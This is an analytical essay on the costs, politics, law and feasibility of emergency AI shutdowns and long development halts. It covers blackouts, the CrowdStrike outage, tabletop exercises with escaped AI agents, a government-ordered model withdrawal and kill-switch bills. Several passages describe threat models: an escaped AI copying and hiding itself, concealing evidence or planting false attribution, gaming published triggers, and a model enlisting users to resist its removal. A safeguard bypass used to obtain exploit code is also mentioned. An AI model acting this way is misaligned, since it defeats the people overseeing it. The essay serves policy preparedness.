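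NetBlocks, a group that monitors the internet, put the direct loss from Iran's internet blackout at $37.35 million a day. Iran's communications minister gave a similar figure, $35.7 million. Independent economists put the daily loss at $70 million to $80 million including indirect damage, according to NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group. Independent Persian gives NetBlocks' total for the blackout as $3.287 billion. That total is the daily figure multiplied by 88, so it doesn't account for businesses that found ways to cope or for those whose losses grew as the weeks passed.

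Despite public anger, the blackout lasted almost seven weeks beyond the ceasefire of 8 April. But the government kept state websites and essential services running on a domestic network and let approved businesses buy special SIM cards for up to about $100 each, according to ThePrint's *Iran's 70-day internet blackout cripples businesses, threatens mass layoffs* (2026). Even after reconnection, traffic settled at about 59% of its earlier level, according to Ohlsen's *Natural disasters and government interference* (2026), which uses data from the network company Cloudflare.

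Some governments shut down the internet for much smaller reasons, such as to stop cheating in exams. Ohlsen counts ten such shutdowns in Sudan in April 2026 and three in Iraq in June, each lasting between 90 minutes and three and a half hours.

Iran could cut off 90 million people because its international internet traffic passes through a few state-controlled companies. The state may lose that control if the satellite service Starlink spreads widely. In September a deputy minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said the government would then have to cut the country's electricity instead. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) suggests that his statement was mainly meant to discourage people from buying terminals, because a power cut would also stop banks, hospitals and the state's own work.

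Blackouts like Iran's are evidence that a determined government can make a population bear large losses for months. They are weaker evidence about democracies, where courts and voters could end a shutdown sooner. Cutting a country's links abroad also leaves the computers inside it running, so it would not stop an AI already there.

### When a shared system fails

Accidents give a better idea of how losses spread. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but it included many in airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Parametrix, an insurer, estimated that the 500 largest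 American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

So a stop of an hour or so can take days to undo. We can't predict how long an AI's users would need to recover just by knowing that a switch can halt it in 35 seconds.

In March 2026 drones struck two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged its infrastructure in Bahrain. Ohlsen reports that at the end of April Amazon still could not reliably run customers' applications in its Emirates region. Those customers could rent machines in another region, but if every AI service stopped, customers would have no other provider.

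### What turning off AI would interrupt in 2026

OpenAI reported in February 2026 that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week. Early in the year, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned about $650 billion in capital spending for 2026, much of it on AI data centres and chips. By July, roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

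If those shares lost half their value, the whole market would fall by about 20% even if no other share moved. Warwick reported that airline shares lost almost half their value on the first day of trading after the 11 September attacks. A 20% fall would be smaller than the American market's 34% drop in early 2020, but other shares would probably fall too.

The cost of lost work is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's central estimate was that OpenAI's models did as much work as 7 million people. If each person's work was worth $100 a day, stopping OpenAI's services would cost $700 million a day, or $21 billion over 30 days. Across Epoch's interval, the daily cost would range from $40 million to $30 billion. Stopping other developers' models too would raise the cost, while people doing the work themselves would lower it.

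An average like that also obscures where AI would be hardest to replace. Anthropic disclosed in June that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, Axios reported. In a complete shutdown, engineers at such a company would lose their main tool just when they needed to repair their systems.

A training pause would interrupt almost none of this, because customers would keep the models they already had. The immediate costs would be idle chips, delayed products and lower share prices.

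### When does shutting down pay?

Suppose that stopping all AI services for a month would cost the world $100 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster costing $10 trillion. As in Milinski's game, paying for safety makes sense on average if the chance of disaster is greater than the cost of safety divided by the loss. Here, that threshold is $100 billion ÷ $10 trillion, or 1%.

No single actor bears all of either sum. Each compares its own cost with its own loss:

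| Who decides | Own cost of the shutdown | Own loss in the disaster | Probability at which shutting down pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole world | $100 billion | $10 trillion | 1% |
| A developer | $20 billion | $200 billion | 10% |
| A data centre operator | $1 billion | $2 billion | 50% |

The developer in this example cannot lose more than the $200 billion it is worth, however much harm its model does to others. At a 5% risk, a shutdown would save the world an average of $400 billion after its cost. But the developer would have to pay $20 billion to avoid an expected loss of $10 billion, so it would keep the model running. The Department of Commerce made the same point about the Y2K computer bug, warning that firms might choose repairs that were rational for them but bad for other people.

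Compensation can close the gap. A government promise to cover $15 billion of the developer's cost would lower the developer's threshold from 10% to 2.5%. Congress paid the airlines after they had complied with the grounding, but an AI company deciding within hours whether to shut down would need to know beforehand that the money was coming.

Doubt about whether a shutdown will work, by contrast, raises the thresholds. If a shutdown has only an even chance of preventing the disaster, every threshold doubles. The world should then act when the probability of disaster reaches 2% and the developer when it reaches 20%, and the data centre operator would gain nothing by acting even if disaster were certain.

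False alarms would be a political problem even if the arithmetic were right. If governments shut AI down whenever the risk reached 1%, about 99 of every 100 shutdowns at that level of risk would prove unnecessary. Each time, critics could point to a $100 billion bill, just as critics of the Y2K repairs pointed to a similar bill when computers kept working in 2000.

These calculations apply to a disaster that most people would survive. If the disaster would kill everyone, including the developer's managers, their threshold might be far below 10%, provided they believed the danger was real.

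### Who would resist?

Users would barely notice a pause in training, but investors would have the most to lose, because share prices already include expected profits from models that don't exist yet. Developers also raise money by promising better models, so a long pause could leave some unable to pay for the data centres they have ordered. The US government's rescue of the airlines came to $15 billion, including loan guarantees, according to Warwick. Compensating AI investors for a long pause could cost many times that.

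Firms that depend on AI would probably care more about a stop to services. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to plan for one. Firms without a plan would have reason to lobby for exemptions like those Iran gave to approved businesses. Each exemption would leave some machines running, which could defeat a shutdown meant to remove every copy of an escaped AI, though it would matter little if the aim were to save money or calm a market.

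Armed forces might refuse to shut down their AI. Commanders in a war would have to switch off tools that help keep their soldiers alive, such as the Pentagon's Maven system, and trust that the enemy had done the same. Military networks are partly separate from commercial ones, so a government could plausibly order a civilian shutdown and exempt its army, but rival governments would notice.

Some users would resist because they are fond of a particular model. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default in ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, describing the old model as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers (*Empathy Is Not What Changed*, 2026). One Japanese user wrote, "I cried all morning" (translated in *The GPT-4o Shock*, 2025).

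*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that 402 of 1,482 posts (27%) expressed a bond with the model. Others came from people who had built their work around it or who objected to losing the choice. The protest also became organised. In a collection of about 57,000 posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classed 11% as mainly about collective action and 10% as about users' rights and the governance of AI.

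OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT anyway in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The protesters had delayed its retirement by about six months. They were a small minority, and posts under a protest hashtag can't show how other users felt. But this was a mild withdrawal, because users lost one model and could immediately switch to a newer one, and many more people would miss AI if all of it were shut down.

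The protests worry some researchers for another reason. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. The protests did not require GPT-4o to plan them, but a system trying to stay online could ask its users for help, and they might sincerely give it.

### What people have put up with

Still, people have given up much more than a month of AI when they could see the danger. The GPT-4o protesters had no danger to weigh against what they were losing. In 2020 billions of people gave up work, school and the company of their families, and most did so before anyone had punished them for refusing. Japan bore the cost of idle reactors for years, at 0.65% of its output. The same share of world output would be about $750 billion a year, more than the four American technology companies were planning to invest in 2026.

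The airlines also didn't demand payment before grounding their planes on 11 September. Everyone had seen the same pictures on television, so nobody needed persuading that the danger was real or that others would act.

A visible AI attack could change the calculation in the same way. It would make disaster look more likely, and it would also make a shutdown cheaper, because some of the services that a shutdown would interrupt would already have failed. Hospitals that had already lost their systems, for example, would have little reason to object. If half of the services had failed, the $100 billion cost in the example would drop to $50 billion, and the world's threshold would drop from 1% to 0.5%.

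A shutdown may come too late to contain a dangerous AI. On September 11, 2001, controllers grounded aircraft after three had hit buildings, and most governments ordered COVID-19 lockdowns after the virus had reached their countries. Acting late still saved lives in both cases, because a grounded aircraft can't be hijacked and a virus can't plan a way around a lockdown. An escaped AI could use the delay to copy itself to other machines.

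## Who would order a shutdown, and could they decide in time?

Some of that delay would come before anyone gave an order, while officials worked out what was happening and argued about what to do. No government has had to decide whether to shut down an escaped AI. The closest evidence comes from exercises in which people act out the decision, and from an event in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models.

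### An attack with no known attacker

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times starting in spring 2025. Participants played the Principals Committee, the cabinet secretaries and agency heads who advise the American president on national security. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation.

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and the intelligence agencies don't know who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking control of factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody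 knows their goals.

In every run the players spent much of the first turn discussing who had done it, because that determined what they wanted to do:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
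| A rogue AI | Lock down networks everywhere, fast | Essential partner |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help in locking down networks. The players also feared further attacks, and said that not knowing whether more were coming would push them towards more aggressive action. They were therefore under pressure to retaliate before they knew who was responsible.

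A government in that position may have to act on a guess. Suppose it has only two suspects, China and a rogue AI, and that wrongly confronting China would do three times as much damage as wrongly cooperating with it. The government should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the AI is responsible. A president might still demand much better odds, because cooperating with China would look terrible if China had attacked Los Angeles.

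The players looked for "no-regret options", steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. So at least part of an emergency shutdown could begin before anyone had agreed who was to blame. But in every run the players doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown. They didn't know which systems were most at risk and wanted a list of what to unplug.

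Once the players knew that AI agents were responsible, they wanted international cooperation, including with China, and a way to counterattack. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks needed to coordinate a response. Two groups discussed what role the public should play but could not agree. Some players wanted civilians to destroy potentially dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

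### The shutdown that took months

David Krueger, who thinks leaders could act without a disaster, took part in a different exercise in Washington, based on *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI. The players included well-known AI thinkers and former senior officials. In the exercise, they got about as clear a warning as possible when an AI went rogue, and they responded by shutting AI down internationally and unplugging the servers.

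They still lost, because the shutdown took a few months and by then a very intelligent AI was hiding on a handful of computers. At the end, most of the players agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and find some way to expand its power.

These players noticed the danger, identified its cause and agreed on a drastic response, which is more than many pessimists expect of governments. They failed because they were slow to carry it out. They had also switched off every AI that might have competed with the escaped one. At least some players in each run of Robot Insurgency wanted to keep developing AI for cyberdefence, which would avoid that problem, but only if the defensive systems were trustworthy. Officials would have to judge that during the crisis, after someone had already misjudged the AI that caused it.

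We can't estimate from either exercise how likely a real response is to succeed. Krueger's group lost because of its members' untested beliefs about what a hidden superintelligence could do. RAND's designers deliberately emphasised loss of control, and they wrote the agents' spread into the second turn before any player had made a decision, so the players' view that an effective response was nearly impossible partly reflected the script. The players also had a confirmed culprit after a week, which responders in a real crisis might never have. Every player was on the American side, so the exercise could not test whether China would agree to help.

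All four groups of players found that their response depended on attribution and that the government had a poor ability to shut down the systems at risk. Their agreement is more informative because the groups were so different. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials. Nine of the twelve players in one run were junior analysts, while everyone in another run was a current or former official.

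Exercises are best at exposing missing tools, because players notice a tool is missing when they try to use it. They also give practice to people who might have to make the real decision. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals had exploited a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks.

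### False alarms and missed emergencies

Shutting down AI over a false alarm interrupts useful services and makes the next warning less believable. Mengesha adds that false alarms create pressure to relax safety standards. If officials miss a real emergency, the harm accumulates, and it can grow much worse each day if the AI copies itself. A system that doubled its copies daily would have multiplied them by 128 in the week that the Robot Insurgency players waited for an attribution.

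Better investigation reduces both mistakes, unless the AI can interfere with it. Suppose that out of 1,000 alarming incidents, ten are real emergencies. Investigators normally recognise nine of the ten, and wrongly raise the alarm over 5% of the rest. Now suppose that the AIs behind the real emergencies can hide enough evidence that investigators recognise only three:

| | Evidence intact | AI hides evidence |
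|---|---|---|
| Real emergencies recognised, out of 10 | 9 | 3 |
| False alarms, out of 990 harmless incidents | About 50 | About 50 |
| Chance that an incident is real if investigators raise the alarm | 15% | 6% |
| Chance that it is real if they find nothing wrong | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The chance of a real emergency was 1% before anyone investigated. A clean result lowers it to 0.1% if the evidence is intact, but only to 0.7% if evidence has been hidden, in which case officials have learned almost nothing.

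An AI might also raise false alarms until officials stopped responding, or plant false evidence pointing to a rival state. False evidence would be especially harmful in a crisis like Robot Insurgency, because it would set the United States and China against each other when they most needed to cooperate. Investigators can partly protect themselves by relying on evidence the AI can't reach, such as another company's network records or a meter on the building's power supply.

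Officials can also order a short pause to give themselves more time to decide. In the earlier example, stopping all AI services for a month cost $100 billion, or about $140 million an hour. At that rate, a 12-hour pause would cost around $1.7 billion. If it would prevent a $10 trillion disaster, it would be worth ordering whenever the chance of that disaster was above about 1 in 6,000. The true cost would be higher, because services often take longer to restart than to stop. A pause also helps only if it contains the AI. Even so, officials should probably be much readier to order a brief pause than a long one. OpenAI's rule of pausing first after a serious alert follows the same logic.

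### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos was available only to a few trusted partners for cyberdefence. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it cut off all users.

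The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic later learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to find several software weaknesses and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

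The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much this mattered. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents the government's case through David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, who said that the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models already on sale could find the same weaknesses, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration.

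Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. Access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests.

If Anthropic's account is right, the withdrawal was close to a false alarm, and it was damaging. CEPA, a think tank, argued that the order hurt the people defending networks against attacks and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) also described harm to allied countries' cyber capabilities. But the government may have seen evidence it has not published, and the filter closed a real gap.

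As a test of speed, the episode is encouraging. A government ordered two of the world's most capable models withdrawn, and they were withdrawn worldwide within three days of their release. It moved this fast partly by skipping steps. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The order also went to a single company that had full control of the models and chose to obey. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Anthropic worked with the government instead of going to court.

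### Was the order legal?

Commerce relied on its power to require a licence for a particular export by sending the company a private letter. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but has never used one this broad.

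Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis uncertain. The letter cited a rule on military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter itself applied to foreigners of every nationality. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither establishes that letting someone use a model amounts to exporting it.

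Under American rules, revealing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. This applies only if the company "releases" the technology, and someone who asks Fable a question sees only the answer, never the model file or its code. The Commerce Department could reply that foreign rivals can train their own models on millions of such answers. But the Harvard Law Review points out that engineers can also reverse-engineer an ordinary program from its machine-readable version, yet the rules do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner as this kind of export.

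Rozenshtein finds the authority plausible, at least for the model file and perhaps for dangerous answers. He doubts it covers all use of a model over the internet. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access. A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

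Even if the order was lawful, export law would be a poor tool for shutting down a dangerous AI. It restricts who may receive a technology, and the Fable order led to a worldwide withdrawal only because Anthropic could not separate Americans from everyone else. A company that could check nationality might obey the same order and keep serving American customers. An AI that escaped onto machines inside the United States would also not have been exported.

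### Who can order what

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the American government a more direct power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it. Like the successful policy entrepreneurs Kingdon describes, the sponsors already had a proposal when the news made one timely.

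A House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. The bill would cover companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model that cost more than $100 million to train, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. These companies would have to keep the technical means to stop the model and cut off users. Rep. Ted Lieu's office says they would also have to report incidents and preserve records for investigators.

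Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports a fine of up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. That is about 15 times the daily revenue of a model that earns $500 million a year. A company earning $40 billion a year from its model would take in about $110 million a day, so it could pay the fine and keep most of the money. Few companies would openly defy the government during an emergency, but the largest developers, whose models are probably the most dangerous, would have the weakest financial reason to obey.

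The attack in Robot Insurgency killed 26 people, well above the bill's threshold. But Homeland Security would have needed to know that an AI was responsible, and whose it was, before it could send anyone an order. By the second turn, a developer could have fully obeyed the order without stopping the copies of the AI that were taking over factories. Rep. Ted Lieu has also said that the bill as written would not affect models that anyone can download, according to his office.

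PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* listed the bill as still in committee in August. Another bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Neither bill has become law.

Most rules in force require companies to report or prepare, but do not let officials stop a model. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) compare several in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents. The EU's code of practice allows two days when an incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The code is voluntary, but companies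 can use it to show that they are meeting binding duties under the AI Act.

The AI Act also goes further than the American state laws. As adopted in 2024, it lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine the company if it refuses. This power is more like a car recall than a switch that could be used within the hour. Hale reported that Britain's government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026.

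China includes AI on a national list of emergencies, and it also has more detailed plans. Zhang and colleagues describe guidelines, issued in September 2025, that sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They set out how providers should prepare for incidents, watch for them, respond and recover, and they recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. But the guidelines deal mainly with security breaches and harmful content, and Zhang and colleagues think China still lacks adequate measures to prevent catastrophes. They want regulators to require developers to test for dangerous abilities and decide in advance how to respond if they find any.

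| Place | Who can do what | Evidence needed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, export controls | Commerce can require a licence for foreigners to use a named model | Its own assessment, with no published reasons | Used once, on two models; legality disputed |
| United States, AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown | Loss of control, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Bill |
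| California | Developers must report incidents | Imminent risk of death or serious injury, for the 24-hour deadline | In force |
| European Union | The Commission can seek a restriction or recall | Non-compliance or serious systemic risk | Law |
| Britain | No dedicated kill switch | – | Government rejected calls for one |
| China | Providers should detect, report and handle incidents | Four levels of severity | Guidelines |

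The table covers only powers designed for AI or already used on it. In an emergency, a government might also use its general powers over companies, or call the chief executive. China's government could probably stop a Chinese company's model without any law about AI.

### Could officials abuse a kill switch?

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a shutdown switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Vague powers could let an administration punish a company it dislikes, or threaten to. They could also fail in a real emergency, if officials spent the first day arguing about whose decision it was.

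The June withdrawal gives the first worry some support. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had designated the company a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This doesn't prove that the motive was political, but Commerce published neither its evidence nor a standard it would apply to everyone, so outsiders had no good way to rule that out.

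Kessler testified that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce. Anthropic later wrote that researchers from the center had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both statements could be true, since strong safeguards may still have a serious flaw, but a published assessment would have shown whether the order was reasonable.

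The threat of such orders can also influence companies that never receive one. An executive order of 2 June asks developers to share their most advanced models with the government up to 30 days before release. The process is voluntary. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the process.

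The Kill Switch Act would be less arbitrary, because a court can verify deaths and damage. But people would have to die or lose a great deal of money before either threshold was met. A system that behaved well until it was ready to cause harm would not meet either one in time. The bill's other condition, loss of control, could apply sooner, but it depends much more on judgement and on the developer's willingness to admit what has happened.

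The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) claims that a mandatory switch would be dangerous in itself. It could be, if an attacker or a rogue AI gained control of it and used it against hospitals or the AI systems defending a network. That risk is a reason to guard the switch and to require more than one person to use it, though each additional approval would delay a shutdown.

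Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write the standards. Officials could more easily act fast and still be restrained if the strictest checks came after the order. For example, the law might let them stop a model for 72 hours on reasonable suspicion but require a judge's approval to extend the stop. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 18 days, so under such a rule the government would have had to defend its evidence in the first week.

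### Deciding before the crisis

Chatham House recommends emergency powers that take effect automatically when certain conditions are met. Officials could then demand data from companies, impose temporary restrictions and contact other governments, subject to judicial limits and public scrutiny. Automatic triggers would make it less likely that each government waits to see whether the others find the evidence convincing.

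Governments have few agreed triggers for a shutdown. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States lacks both a standard way to evaluate a model's risks and proportionate remedies, which leaves it with blunt tools. After the June withdrawal, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a severity scale for methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. It would score each method on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily someone could find it. The scale is meant for misuse by people, so it would not help officials judge whether an AI had escaped by itself.

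Publishing a trigger also lets a deceptive AI learn what to avoid. Mengesha suggests that everyone could see the scenarios in a public registry, but only some could see the detailed response plans. This would make the plans harder to evade, but it would weaken one of the registry's benefits, because those who cannot see a plan have less reason to rely on it.

A much simpler step would be for companies, data centres and governments to keep a list of people on duty who have the authority to act. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* warns that a developer who noticed a serious problem in another company's system might need hours, days or longer to reach the right people and persuade them to shut it down. ControlAI campaigns for strict limits on AI, but this weakness is plausible and easy to fix. The Robot Insurgency players worried about compromised networks, so it would also make sense to keep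 a copy of the list on paper and agree on a backup way to talk.

Drills would show whether any of this worked. A tabletop discussion can show that nobody knows whom to call, but not that a switch is broken. A real incident in September showed OpenAI that one was. Regular tests on live systems might find such faults earlier, though some computing time would be lost. Officials could also practise issuing an order late on a Friday, which is when Anthropic received its order.

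Chatham House recommends drafting agreements between governments before a crisis makes them politically possible. It cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which extended the ozone treaty to another group of gases, used mainly in cooling. A full draft had existed for years, so governments could move relatively quickly once they were ready to agree. A draft on AI emergencies might specify what countries must report, to whom and how soon, and leave the harder question of enforcement until later. The US and China could send such reports through their new incident channel.

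Chatham House also wants countries to jointly investigate incidents and announce who or what was responsible. It suggests starting with teams of technical experts from allied countries, perhaps organised by the international network of government AI safety institutes. Allies already share intelligence, so they could begin soon. But in a crisis like Robot Insurgency, the government that most needed convincing might be China's, which would have little reason to trust an American-led team that said no state was to blame. Chinese and American experts would have to examine the same evidence within days or even hours, and each government would have to show the other records it normally keeps secret.

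## Could rivals keep to a halt in AI development?

American and Chinese experts who examined the same evidence might persuade their governments to stop one dangerous AI. Getting both governments to stop building better AI for decades is harder. In an emergency shutdown, people can often see whether the system is still causing harm. If a halt works, nothing visible happens, so each government has to trust that laboratories it can't see are following the rules. Governments may also be more tempted to cheat during a halt, because a secret project gains more on rivals that have stopped.

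Even if cheating is rare in any given year, it becomes likely over a long halt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten countries could each run a serious secret project, and each has a 2% chance of starting one in any given year. The chance that nobody starts one is 99.6% during a one-week shutdown, but under 2% over a 20-year halt (0.98<sup>200</sup>). Halving the rate of cheating would raise the 20-year figure only to 13%. If inspectors caught 90% of secret projects in time, the chance that none escaped them over the 20 years would be 67%, and if they caught 99% it would be 96%. The calculation assumes that countries decide independently, when in fact one suspected cheat would tempt the rest. It still shows why most plans for a halt are largely about inspection.

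### Four attempts at restraint

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. The authority would have had its own inspectors, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its few bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and agree on controls afterwards. Either order would have left one side exposed while it waited for the other to act. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the Americans began a new series of nuclear tests 17 days after Baruch's speech. The plan failed at the UN, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

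The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, required less. Five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them, and every other member promised not to acquire any. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure the nuclear material at sites that members declare. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined, cheated and left. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme as a member, and inspectors did not discover its full extent until after the 1991 Gulf War, because they had been visiting only the sites Iraq declared.

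This is a respectable record for nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues, whose draft AI treaty borrows from the nuclear precedent, point out that a halt in AI development would have to avoid even one such failure, because a single superintelligence anywhere might destroy everyone.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but had no inspectors. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed and then expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. Anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the programme only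 after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992.

Ken Alibek, a former leader of the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were also violating the Biological Weapons Convention until he toured their old facilities in 1991. The United States had abandoned its programme in 1969. So a country can break an agreement partly because it can't verify that its rival is keeping it. Inspections would have helped to reassure the Soviets as well as to catch them.

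The fourth case involved scientists instead of states. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The group feared, for example, creating bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from tumour viruses. Nobody inspected laboratories, but funders and colleagues would have noticed if anyone had published results from the postponed experiments. Researchers are generally thought to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

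That pause lasted about seven months, in a small field where few people could yet make money from the technique. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the gene for insulin, used a piece of bacterial DNA that regulators had not yet certified. The team destroyed its clones and started again, but the episode suggests how quickly a valuable prize can tempt researchers to break a voluntary rule.

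### How unusual is restraint?

Four famous cases may give a poor idea of how often people hold back, since a technology that nobody builds attracts little attention. Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that restraint is more common than people in her field assumed. Her examples include human cloning, genetic modification of people, nuclear power, geoengineering and many kinds of medical research. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus for decades, although the bacterium kills around half a million people a year. Countries have mostly avoided genetically enhancing their citizens, even though doing so might give them an advantage and they have signed no treaty about it.

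Grace also objected to calling AI an arms race, because winning could kill the winner. If rivals believed this, the halt would be a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to stop as long as the others do, instead of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by continuing whatever the others do.

Her list is good evidence that people don't always build whatever is profitable, but it is weaker evidence about rivals who think the technology would decide who dominates the world. Distaste, liability and slow regulators explain much of the restraint, and few of the examples involved a powerful country giving up something it thought its enemy was about to get. Some of the restraints were also broken. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of two babies, and a court sent him to prison for it. The norm against doing this survived because two edited babies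 did not threaten anyone else.

### A draft treaty for AI

The agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in November 2025 would keep existing AI services running and prohibit the work that leads to much more capable systems. Its limits depend on how many calculations a training run uses:

| Calculations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Approval and monitoring, using only methods on an approved list |
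| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited |

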